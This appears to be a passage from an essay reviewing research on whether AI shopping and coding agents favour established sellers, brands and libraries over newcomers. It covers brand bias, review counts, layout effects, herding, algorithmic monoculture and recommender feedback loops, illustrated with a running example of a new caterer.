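An agent may therefore be able to help newcomers without hiring them. When it turns a caterer down, it can tell the platform which check the caterer failed. The host still gets the best available dinner, and the report takes almost no extra work because the agent has already done the checking. Even someone who thinks an agent should serve only its user could accept this, as long as the user agrees to share the information.

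Agents wouldn't need to publish their conversations, because in the model of Lucier and colleagues, counts of how often each firm has passed and failed each check are enough. A record might show, for example, that 30 hosts asked about a caterer, that the menu suited 24 of them, and that the caterer was free on the right date for 9 of those. A later agent would see that the menu usually suits hosts and that the main problem is availability.

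This works only for things an agent can check before buying. The new caterer in the running example already offers the right food within the budget, and the agent passes it over only because it has no reviews. Reporting that reason gives later agents no new information. Shared reasons can keep such a caterer under consideration until a host comes along whom the incumbent doesn't suit, but someone still has to be the first to hire it without reviews.

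Even simple counts can reveal private information, as Lucier and colleagues acknowledge. If only three people have asked about a new caterer, and one inquiry failed because the caterer couldn't provide a kosher menu, people in a small town might guess who asked. The platform could wait for more reports before publishing any. But the market can lose a newcomer after a few unlucky inspections, so reports are most useful early on, when they are hardest to anonymise.

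The model also assumes that everybody tells the truth. An incumbent could send agents to inspect a new rival and report failures that never happened. This would be cheaper than posting fake reviews on a site that accepts them only from paying customers, because an inspection requires no purchase. The platform could compare each report with the caterer's own record of the conversation, but the caterer has reasons to lie too. It might answer yes to every question, and hosts would discover only at the party what it couldn't do. If those hosts reported what went wrong, later customers would know, but several dinners might already have been ruined.

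Hosts may also have reasons to keep quiet. An agent that reports "too expensive" reveals something about its user's budget, which caterers could use when they next quote that user a price. And a platform that sells its own brand might prefer not to collect information that helps its rivals.

Finally, an agent can give the wrong reason without anyone intending to deceive. If a model passes over a caterer because it is biased towards famous names, but records that the menu was unsuitable, later agents will learn something false about the menu.

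## Do AI agents favour established options?

An AI agent might sensibly book an established caterer because 400 good reviews make a good dinner likely. It might also rate two caterers equally and pick the name it recognises, or never consider the newer one because that caterer appeared in neither the model's training data nor the search results. The right remedy depends on the reason. A few discounted dinners would help a caterer whose only problem is a short record, but would do little for one that agents never find.

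### When only the name differs

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested whether AI models favour real brands when products differ only in brand. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in English and Chinese, to recommend one skincare product from a list of ten to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. Each list had one product from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, active ingredients, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000). If brand names had no effect, the models would pick the real brand about one time in ten. All three models picked it in every one of the 670 valid trials.

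The invented brands had unfamiliar names but long records, so a lack of reviews can't explain the models' choices. Those choices may still have had some basis, since a model that recognises CeraVe has probably also absorbed what dermatologists and customers have written about it. Chu and Hou's design can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of that knowledge. Many people might also choose CeraVe over nine companies they had never heard of, but Chu and Hou did not run the test on people.

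Chu and Hou doubt that models are also biased against names they have never seen, because the strength of the effect depends on the incumbent. When they repeated the experiment with USB-C cables and AA batteries, the known brand again won every valid trial between identical products. But when an invented brand had a slightly better rating, it beat Duracell 67% of the time and Anker only 43% of the time. Models therefore do recommend unknown names in some cases, though they could still be mildly biased against them.

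When Chu and Hou asked in Chinese for the five best sunscreens, the models named EltaMD in at most 20% of their lists, yet EltaMD won every Chinese trial against the invented sunscreens. This suggests that the models may have been avoiding made-up names like "SolaraTech", although a little familiarity with EltaMD could also explain the result. A test against real but obscure brands would help to settle this.

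### How small an advantage is enough

Chu and Hou next put one invented brand against the real one and gave the invented brand better specifications. The models chose it about 97% of the time. When it was better in only one respect, it reached even odds with any of the following:

- a rating about 0.075 stars higher
- a price 7.3% lower
- 1.6 times as many reviews

Chu and Hou estimated these thresholds by interpolating between identical products and the smallest advantage they tested. They conclude that the incumbent's advantage is fragile, but overcoming it could still be expensive for a seller. A 7.3% discount on a $700 catering bill is $51, more than three times the $15 that made up for the newcomer's missing record in the running example. The invented brands needed their discount even though their records were as good as the incumbent's. Catering may have a different threshold from skincare.

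The averages also combine very different results from different models. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. No rating advantage in the experiment raised its share with Claude above about 42%. A newcomer's prospects may therefore depend heavily on which agent its customers use.

### Why brand can decide every tie but explain little overall

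In a further 14,395 trials, Chu and Hou varied the products' quality on paper, their brand and their position in the list, and measured how much of the variation in the models' rankings went with each. Ratings, prices and reviews together accounted for 82.4%, position for 6.5% and brand for only 1.2%. That seems hard to square with a brand that won 670 trials out of 670, but the average rankings show how both can be true:

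| Quality on paper | Real brand's average rank | Invented brand's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

Most of the variation in rank followed quality. Good products came first and bad ones last, whatever their brand, and going from high to low quality moved a product by almost nine places. Brand mattered only for middling products, where it changed rank by about four places. In the 670 trials, quality did not vary, so the models had little to go on except brand.

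The share of variance that a factor explains therefore depends on how much everything else varies. If Chu and Hou had included fewer very good and very bad products, brand would have explained more of the variance. In real markets, names should matter little where one option is clearly best and a lot where dozens of sellers charge similar prices and have ratings between 4.4 and 4.6. Chu and Hou did not measure how common such near ties are.

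If an agent breaks ties by brand name, that should be easy to fix, since even a strictly loyal agent can pick at random between two equally good options. A provider could also have the agent compare prices, menus and reviews before it sees any names, although this would keep it from using any helpful information the model has about a brand.

Sellers can also break the tie dishonestly. Chu and Hou added a fake clinical trial with 120 participants to an invented brand's description. The brand's share of wins rose from about 4% to 73%, as much as it would with a real improvement of 0.17 stars. In lists of ten, one brand with such a claim cut the incumbent's share from 100% to about 20%. When all nine invented brands made the claim, the incumbent's share recovered to about 94%. Invented brands that made no claim while others did won none of 1,414 runs. An honest newcomer may therefore lose to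 a dishonest one even where the incumbent is easy to beat.

### How much weight agents give to a long record

Most newcomers have fewer reviews than incumbents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* used a mock online store that shows an agent eight listings for a product such as toothpaste or an office lamp. The study randomly changed the listings' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to estimate how each affected the agent's choice. In the October 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, but to very different degrees. A later version, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, found the same general pattern.

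The estimates from 2025 give a rough idea of what a short record costs. For two listings that differ only in their number of reviews, the statistical model implies that

odds of choosing the more reviewed one = (ratio of review counts)^β

where β is 0.415 for Claude, 0.739 for GPT-4.1 and 0.501 for Gemini. If the incumbent has 400 reviews and the newcomer has 4, the odds in the incumbent's favour are about 7 to 1 with Claude, 30 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 10 to 1 with Gemini. A hundredfold difference probably goes well beyond what the experiment tested, so these figures are only illustrative.

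Much of this preference could be sensible. Suppose both caterers average 4.7 stars, caterers in general average 4.3, and the agent treats that general average as if it were worth 20 reviews. Its best estimates of the two caterers' true ratings are then

incumbent: (20 × 4.3 + 400 × 4.7) / 420 = 4.68

newcomer: (20 × 4.3 + 4 × 4.7) / 24 = 4.37

By the same statistical model, a difference of 0.31 stars produces odds of about 5 to 1 with Claude and Gemini, and about 14 to 1 with GPT-4.1. On these assumptions, reasonable caution about short records explains much, but not all, of the agents' preference for the incumbent. This caution could explain the rest if individual reviews are less reliable than I have assumed.

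An agent that passes over a newcomer for this reason is doing its job, and it would choose worse if told to ignore review counts. To be chosen, the newcomer needs a better record or a price low enough to make up for not having one.

Human shoppers also like well-reviewed products, and the agents were roughly as sensitive to price as people are in published estimates. But no people took the same test. Since the models differ so much from one another in how strongly they react to reviews and ratings, most of them must also differ from people.

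Agents can also fail to choose a newcomer that is slightly better. In a separate test, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a different listing about 29% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 15% of the time. Brand didn't differ between the listings, so it can't explain these mistakes. Larger differences in ratings made them much less common.

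### Labels, layout and the first offer

Some store features can favour established products even when the agent has no preference for them. In the mock store, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a store gives such badges to products that already sell well, agents will widen those products' lead.

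A "Sponsored" label had a smaller effect in the other direction, lowering the same 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. This estimate compares products in the same position, but newcomers often have to advertise to get noticed, and advertising usually buys a better position. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top helped a product about as much as halving its price. An advertisement that moves a newcomer up the page could therefore help it far more than the label hurts it.

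All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Claude preferred the two middle ones. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and similar effects appeared when they read a plain ranked list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and the products' market shares changed substantially. A new caterer could gain or lose many customers in the same way, without changing its food.

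Choices also concentrated on a few products, but not always the best-known ones. Among the staplers, for example, no model chose Amazon Basics, a well-known brand. Concentration alone is therefore weak evidence that agents favour incumbents.

Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading models a decision task designed for people and compared the models' choices with people's. The task included defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. The models were sensitive to such cues, which suggests that a store could steer agents towards either established or new options by preselecting them.

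*Magentic Marketplace* simulated markets for restaurants and building contractors, and found that the order in which offers arrived mattered most. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The strongest models showed little bias towards businesses at the top of the search results, so the advantage came from answering quickly.

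This rewards speed, which may or may not favour established businesses. An established caterer can probably afford software that answers within seconds, while a new caterer may be too busy cooking to reply. But a newcomer could also use an AI agent to reply before a slower, older rival. The simulated businesses had menus, prices and amenities but no track records, so the results can't show who would benefit in practice. An agent could largely avoid the problem by waiting for several offers, or for a fixed time, before accepting one.

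### Options the agent never considers

The agents discussed so far were shown the newcomer, but a model asked to suggest a product has to come up with the candidates itself. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. Each model answered the same request 40 times per category with web search turned off, which produced 1,200 lists.

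For drills, every list contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, leaving no room for other brands. Established brands can be left out as well as newcomers. Across the five categories, many large ones never appeared, including Black+Decker and Craftsman for drills, Braun and Philips for coffee makers, and L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for jackets.

Malthouse and colleagues found little sign that models simply name the most popular brands, as measured by a survey-based score for how readily brands come to shoppers' minds. Among cruise lines, for example, the models featured Viking prominently but hardly mentioned Disney, which had a much higher score. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour more expensive brands. Across 82 brands, the best predictor of prominence was how often people searched for the brand online, followed by how much they discussed it there. Advertising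 spending added almost no predictive power once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

These are correlations, so more online searches may not cause more recommendations. Search interest is also a kind of popularity, which a new caterer almost always lacks. I therefore take the study as evidence that models favour brands people look up and talk about, whether or not those brands lead the market. It can't show how often models ignore newcomers, because the researchers drew their brands from market data and from the models' own suggestions in trial runs, which would leave out any brand too new to appear in either.

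More detailed requests helped the omitted brands a little. When Malthouse and colleagues described a customer's budget, experience and plans, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they used language from the brands' own marketing, without naming them, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models evidently had information about both brands but often left them out unless the request contained the right cues.

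This can't help a caterer that opened after the model's training ended, because no wording will make a model recall a business that wasn't in its training data. The agent must find it through search, and a search tool can favour quite different options from the model. In a small test, Chu and Hou used software that compared the meaning of each product description with the customer's request and passed only the five closest matches to the model. On average, the software ranked the real brand 8.5 out of ten. When none of the descriptions made clinical claims, the brand never reached the model, so it never won. When the model received all ten products, the real brand won every time.

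Good search can therefore give an unfamiliar seller a chance that the model alone would not. But Chu and Hou's test used a very simple search tool. A commercial search engine that also ranks sellers by past sales or clicks might restore established sellers' advantage.

Longer lists of search results do not necessarily help either. In *Magentic Marketplace*, only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra results confused some models and included more poor offers, which the agents accepted too quickly. A newcomer may benefit more from appearing among the first few results than from appearing somewhere in the first hundred.

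### What coding agents choose

Software developers face the same choice when they choose *libraries*, packages of ready-made code that other people maintain. A new library needs users to find its faults, and developers increasingly let models choose their libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python programming tasks without saying which libraries to use. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

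Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions to those tasks. This count is therefore weak evidence of bias, though Twist and colleagues take it as a sign of too little variety. The models' use of NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, is better evidence. They used it in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did without it. When asked for the first code of a new database project, all eight models used the same library, SQLAlchemy, at least 99 times out of 100. It may well be a good choice, but models that choose this way would hardly ever try a rival library.

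Coding agents working on real projects seem to use a much wider range of options. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had proposed to public software projects. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries.

That doesn't show that agents have become more adventurous. The changes covered 1,832 projects in four programming languages, and in most cases the projects' developers had probably already chosen the libraries. The agents used many different libraries across these projects, but only 1.3% of the changes added one to a project's list of required software.

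When agents did add libraries, they chose 1,119 different ones in 2,128 additions, though much of that variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid adding libraries because they have trouble installing them and resolving conflicts. If so, agents need better tools rather than more encouragement to try less established libraries. There is also a good reason to stick with what a project already uses, since every new library has to be maintained and kept secure.

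Twist and Zhang did not compare agents with people working on the same projects, although they note that human developers commonly add libraries in some of these languages. If agents take over more of this work and remain as cautious about adding libraries, a new library may have its best chance to gain users when someone starts a project. That is also when the older models in the Python study relied most heavily on a few familiar libraries.

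### Whether models explore when they could benefit

None of these experiments tests exploration directly. In the skincare and brand-list studies, each request was separate, so the model had no later purchases in which to use what it learned, and picking the best-looking option was the right choice. Researchers can test for exploration with bandit problems instead.

Early models were bad at exploring. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems and described the earlier results in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it was asked to reason step by step and given a summary of each option's results instead of the full history. In many other arrangements, the model settled on an option too early and never returned to the best one, much like the greedy buyers in bandit theory.

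Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, separately tested how well models explore and exploit. Models were useful for suggesting promising candidates when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions. They were worse at identifying the best option from past results, where simple linear regression beat them. A provider might therefore do better to have the model propose caterers and an ordinary algorithm decide which to try.

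In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that models which reasoned before answering explored about as much as people did when the options' payoffs stayed fixed. When payoffs changed over time, people were better than the models at checking options they had grown unsure about. The second result is probably more relevant to shopping, because caterers also change as cooks leave and menus get stale.

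Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and today's agents may explore better than any of these. Jha and colleagues ran more recent experiments, but used small models.

Being good at bandit problems would not be enough to make an agent try the new caterer. In these tests, the model that explores also collects the later rewards, but an agent booking for a one-off host does not. That agent would have no reason to explore unless its provider connected its bookings for different users or it was instructed to care about those users.

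### Finding the cause in a particular case

A provider that wants to know why its agent ignored a new caterer would do better to repeat the request many times, changing one thing at a time, than to rely on asking the agent. Twist and colleagues found that the libraries models recommended in words did not reliably predict the ones they used in code.

The provider could first add the new caterer to the list by hand. If the agent then books it for some hosts, the agent had failed to find it, and the provider could improve the search or reserve a few places on the list for new businesses. If the agent still never books it, the provider could give it the incumbent's reviews, changing nothing else. If the agent then books it, the agent had been avoiding it because of its short record. If not, the provider could swap the two caterers' names. If the agent then books whichever caterer has the incumbent's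 name, it is biased towards that name, and the provider can reduce the bias by hiding names or choosing at random between equally good options.

The same caterer can face more than one of these problems, and no other remedy can work until the agent finds the newcomer. Better search and fairer tie-breaks need not lower the quality the user can expect. The question of whether someone should accept a worse dinner so that others can learn arises only when the agent has found a caterer, judged it fairly and still expects it to be worse.

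## Does favouring established options shut out better newcomers?

Suppose agents all over town find the new caterer, judge it fairly and still book the incumbent. The newcomer will have a bad first year, but it may not stay shut out. It needs only enough bookings to build a record that agents can judge like any other. Researchers, however, have mostly measured how concentrated sales are among popular options, which doesn't show whether good newcomers get the few trials they need. They can get those trials even in a concentrated market, and a newcomer that is better than everything else on offer can be overlooked even when sales are spread fairly evenly.

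### What recommendations did to sales

The longest line of research concerns recommender systems, the software behind panels such as "people who bought this also bought". These systems can suffer from *popularity bias*, which means they give already popular options more exposure than their quality or fit warrants. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) used a mathematical model and simulations to explain how this happens. Common recommenders work from past sales and ratings, so they recommend products that already sell, which increases those products' sales further. They can't recommend a product with little history, even one that shoppers would like.

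Fleder and Hosanagar also found that sales can concentrate even as each shopper's choices become more varied. Suppose ten hosts each give two parties a year. Each host uses one caterer for both parties, and no two hosts share a caterer. A recommender system then suggests an eleventh caterer to all ten hosts, and each hires it for one of their two parties. Every host now uses two caterers instead of one, but the eleventh caterer has half of all the parties, whereas each caterer previously had a tenth.

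In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) looked for this pattern on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the site showed a random tenth of its visitors products that similar shoppers had viewed, and showed another tenth products that similar shoppers had bought. The remaining visitors saw no recommendations. The data covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products.

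Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales, but those based on purchases did so more. With them, the store's best-selling narrow product category took 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations. There was no clear drop in the variety each shopper bought, but this is hard to measure because most buyers bought only one item.

Less popular products sold more with recommendations than they would have without them, and they lost market share only because sales of popular products grew even more. A few extra sales help a newcomer that needs a track record, even if its market share falls.

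That reassurance may not apply to shopping agents. Recommendations led the retailer's customers to buy more in total, and purchase-based ones raised purchases per buyer by about 5%. But a host who needs one dinner catered won't order a second because an agent suggests it, so every booking that goes to the incumbent because of its popularity is lost to another caterer.

### When a system learns from its own advice

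Two weeks is too short to show what happens when a recommender keeps learning from purchases that it influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this feedback loop with 100 users and a steady supply of new items. It compared several recommenders with an ideal one that was given exactly how much each user would enjoy each item.

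When a recommendation system trained only once, users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike. When it kept retraining on the latest choices, users' choices became more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but this did not make users enjoy them more. The users who enjoyed their choices least tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

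The simulation probably understates how useful recommendations are, since its users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing. It also automatically mixed new items in with the recommendations, so it can't show what happens to a newcomer that the system leaves out.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from real Amazon purchases and listening histories from Last.fm, a music site, and simulates two years in which eight recommenders retrain every month. It varies how often users follow the recommendations and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all the sales.

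On the Amazon data, sales generally became more unequal as users relied more on recommendations. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored its suggestions to 0.95 when they always followed them. The coefficient would be 0.71 if 29% of items shared all the sales equally, and 0.95 if 5% did. The effects on the music data were much milder. There, one simple recommender, which suggests items similar to those a user already likes, moved some demand towards niche artists.

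Barlacchi and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that recommendations make individuals' choices more varied. In their simulation, choices narrowed over time at every level of reliance on recommendations, although users who relied heavily on them often ended with more varied histories than those who didn't. Choices narrowed even at zero reliance, so recommendations can't be the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, most of their candidates were popular items or their own past favourites, which would narrow anyone's choices.

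These results don't establish that better products get locked out. The Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee and electrical outlets. If people buy more coffee and fewer outlets, we can't infer from that whether a good new coffee can find customers. The set of items was also fixed, so no newcomer arrived partway through.

Newer systems could make the loop stronger. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analysed recommenders built on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They found that small differences in how often items appear in the data can become disproportionately large differences in exposure. Suppose two caterers start with 60% and 40% of bookings, and each round of training makes their next bookings proportional to the square of their previous ones. The leader's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the next bookings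 were proportional to the previous ones, the leader's share would stay at 60%.

Han and colleagues also found that when users follow AI suggestions and platforms retrain on the resulting choices, rarely chosen options can be the first to disappear. Their analysis is theoretical, and a platform that knows about the problem can correct for it. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to account for earlier recommendations. Users' choices became less alike, and users enjoyed them more.

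### Music Lab, with people and with language models

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment, now known as Music Lab, on how popularity leads to more popularity. Participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands in an online market. One group saw no information about other people's choices. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

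The same songs did not win in every world, so quality alone did not decide success. Seeing download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of downloads. In later, more reassuring analyses, songs that people liked when choosing independently could recover from a bad start, and popularity moved closer to independent taste as downloads accumulated.

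Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents across 13 language models. Each agent received an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It read 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. Another 11,520 were split into 16 worlds of 720 and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in their world. The songs appeared in random order in half of these worlds and were ranked by number of recommendations in the other half.

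To measure how far the counts pulled agents away from independent judgment, Hashemi and colleagues used

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p/q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, and q is its share when agents chose independently. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the songs were also ranked.

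These multiples exaggerate the difference, because divergence rises faster than the shares change. With two equally appealing songs, an 80–20 split has almost ten times the divergence of a 60–40 split but is only three times as far from an even split. Nine times the divergence therefore means a shift in shares closer to three times as large, and four times the divergence means one closer to twice as large.

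More capable models herded less. When the songs were ranked, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was more than eight times as high. Today's best models are stronger than any of the 13, so they may well herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues warn that herding could return on harder tasks or when agents talk to each other.

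The models were also worse than people at recovering from a misleading start. Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent choices. With people, the later half matched the independent choices better than the earlier half did in 15 of the 16 worlds. With models, it matched better in some worlds and worse in others, and the average change was close to zero when songs were ranked. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in those ranked worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. A longer experiment might still have found a recovery.

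The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. People listened to real songs by unknown bands, while agents read the lyrics of songs that an AI music generator had written. People chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they wanted to keep, while agents had to pick exactly four and recommend them to others. A model that can't hear the music may have less to judge a song by, so relying more on the counts may be sensible. To separate the effects of the task from differences between people and models, researchers would have to give people the same lyrics and instructions.

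All 48 songs started with no recommendations, so the experiment shows how early luck can turn into a lasting lead. Even with a perfect comparison, it wouldn't show what happens to a good song that arrives when others already have 400 recommendations, which is closer to the new caterer's position. More encouragingly, the counts influenced the outcome less when agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. An agent that looks closely at more caterers might also depend less on what earlier customers chose.

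### When every agent has the same favourite

Agents can crowd onto one option without seeing each other's choices. If many people rely on the same model, or on models that evaluate options similarly, they tend to get the same answer. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can all end up worse off because they make the same mistakes, even if the algorithm is better than any method they would have used alone.

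A newcomer can be more likely to be shut out when agents share one model. Suppose ten hosts use unrelated agents, each with a 20% chance of booking a new caterer. The chance that none of them books it is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. Now suppose all ten use one shared model that is better at spotting good newcomers and has a 40% chance of booking this one for everybody. The caterer can expect four bookings instead of two, but its chance of getting none rises from 11% to 60%. If one dinner is enough to show how good a caterer is, later hosts gain more from ten separate 20% chances of a trial than from a single 40% chance.

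*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives reasons to expect more uniform demand from agents than from people. Models learn from overlapping data, have similar designs and tend to reproduce average preferences. The paper offers no new data, and it notes that agents could become more varied if they learned what their own users like.

Telling agents that variety will be rewarded may not be enough to make them vary their choices. In a 2026 study by Ballestero and colleagues, language models and people played games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. People varied their choices more when the games rewarded it, but the models kept making similar choices.

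### How a crowded market made room for newcomers

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used a simulated freight market to test what happens when suppliers can serve only a limited number of customers at once. Fifty agents, each acting for a company with goods to move, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

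Each agent saw a list of firms with their prices, sizes and customer ratings, and ranked its top three. The highest-ranked of the three with room took the load. A firm that had to turn work away raised its price the next day. Some firms started with no reviews, and firms could earn them only by carrying loads.

Monoculture appeared on the first day. When all 50 agents used OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of them had the same first choice, depending on the simulation. Models from all three companies also had the same favourite when given the same set of firms. But the favourite couldn't carry everyone's goods, so many loads went to second and third choices. Its price also rose until cheaper firms with few or no reviews looked attractive. In one simulation, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% over the month.

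The best of the little-known firms in that simulation was good enough to earn good reviews for 90% of its loads, but only one of its first four reviews was good. A chooser who always picked the highest-rated firm might never have used it again. But in the simulated market, the firm carried 81 loads in a month, and its displayed rating rose from 0.25 to 0.84.

Ezaki and colleagues then slowed the price changes to find out whether prices or full trucks had caused the favourite to lose customers. The favourite lost customers more slowly but ended with about the same share. Firms that started without ratings still carried 160 loads, compared with 196 at the normal speed. Full trucks caused most of the favourite's loss, and prices mainly determined how quickly it happened.

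This was expensive for shippers. As the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, their benefit from each load halved. First choices also didn't always even out across firms. In the final week of one simulation, the favourite still drew most of the first choices from agents that prioritised reliability, capacity or specialty, and four firms received no first choices.

Showing agents how much room each firm had left worked better than waiting for the favourite to fill up. It cut concentration by about a third and doubled shippers' benefit, because agents stopped asking for trucks that weren't available. Mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect, probably because the models favoured the same firm.

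The simulation makes trials look safer than they are. A firm's reliability affected its reviews but not whether goods arrived, so an agent lost nothing by choosing an unreliable firm. A host who tries a bad caterer does lose something. Firms in the simulation also couldn't grow, shut down or join the market. A popular caterer can hire a second crew, and then fewer hosts will have to look elsewhere.

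All 50 agents also had nearly the same instructions, which probably made the first day's crowding worse than it would be among agents designed by different companies. However, the ten agents instructed to put cost first spread their choices over the cheaper firms. Differences between users can therefore help newcomers here too, as the theory of greedy choice predicts.

The new caterer also gets trials when the incumbent is fully booked. Hosts whom the incumbent turns away can expect a dinner worth 15 less, just as a deliberate explorer would, but their agents have not been disloyal. If the incumbent is never full, the new caterer gets no trials this way.

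### Software never fills up

A software library can serve a million projects as easily as ten, and if it is free, its price doesn't rise when more people use it. So neither of the forces that helped the new trucking firms applies here. The older coding models that almost always chose the same database library could have gone on choosing it indefinitely, without anyone having to try a rival.

Popularity can also make software better. Users report faults, write guides and answer each other's questions, and models learn from all of this. An incumbent library may then deserve its lead even if a newcomer has the better design. To overtake it, the newcomer has to be good enough to make up for having fewer users, and it can't gain users until people try it.

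Software is often easier to try than a wedding caterer, because an agent can install a new library in a separate copy of a project, run the project's tests and delete the copy if they fail. For qualities that tests reveal, such as speed and correct output, coding agents could try many newcomers without making their users worse off. Tests can't show whether a library's maintainers will still fix security flaws in three years, so a long record would remain some reason to prefer an established library.

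Some software also has capacity limits. A hosted service can run short of computers, and a small team of maintainers can fall behind on requests for help. Customers who tire of waiting may try something else. But an online company can usually add computers faster than a caterer can train cooks, so these openings for newcomers may not last long.

### What untried newcomers are worth

How much a market loses by ignoring newcomers depends partly on whether anyone could have predicted which ones were good. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) examines this question in recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as technology changed.

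If record companies often guess wrong about which songs are best, releasing more music will bring out some of the best songs of all. The common *long tail* argument assumes that companies know which songs are best and would have released them anyway. The extra songs would then each please only a few listeners, so releasing more music would mostly benefit people with unusual tastes.

Suppose nine songs are worth 1 to 9 to a listener who wants only the best one available. A company that can predict quality perfectly and releases three songs will choose those worth 7, 8 and 9, so releasing the other six would add nothing for this listener. If the company can't predict quality at all, it releases three at random, and the best of them is worth 7.5 on average. Releasing all nine would raise that to 9.

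Real companies are somewhere in between. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated how much listeners gained from the tripling when companies could forecast a song's appeal only imperfectly, and how much listeners would have gained if companies had known the appeal in advance. The first gain was more than fifteen times the second in an early version of the study, and perhaps more than ten times in the 2016 version. In the published version, Aguiar and Waldfogel claim only that the first gain was substantially larger. The ratio evidently depends on the assumptions, but in all three versions, new products are much more valuable when their quality is unpredictable.

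The new caterers in the running example are unpredictable too, since each has a 0.3 chance of being very good. If three open, the chance that at least one is very good is 66%, and if ten open, it is 97%. The town gains from having more of them even though most will be mediocre, but each additional one adds less, because a second very good caterer helps little when hosts can already book the first.

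This gain depends on people finding the good newcomers. A potential surprise hit does listeners no good if nobody plays it. Good newcomers are easier to find in music than in catering, because a listener can judge a song in a few minutes. If agents keep passing over new caterers, the town may pay for ten new kitchens while residents still eat the incumbent's food.

Better prediction would make lock-out less harmful. An agent that could judge a new caterer from its menu, its suppliers and the cook's previous jobs would need fewer trials, and most of the newcomers it ignored would deserve it. A model that is confident but wrong would make lock-out more harmful, especially if everybody used it.

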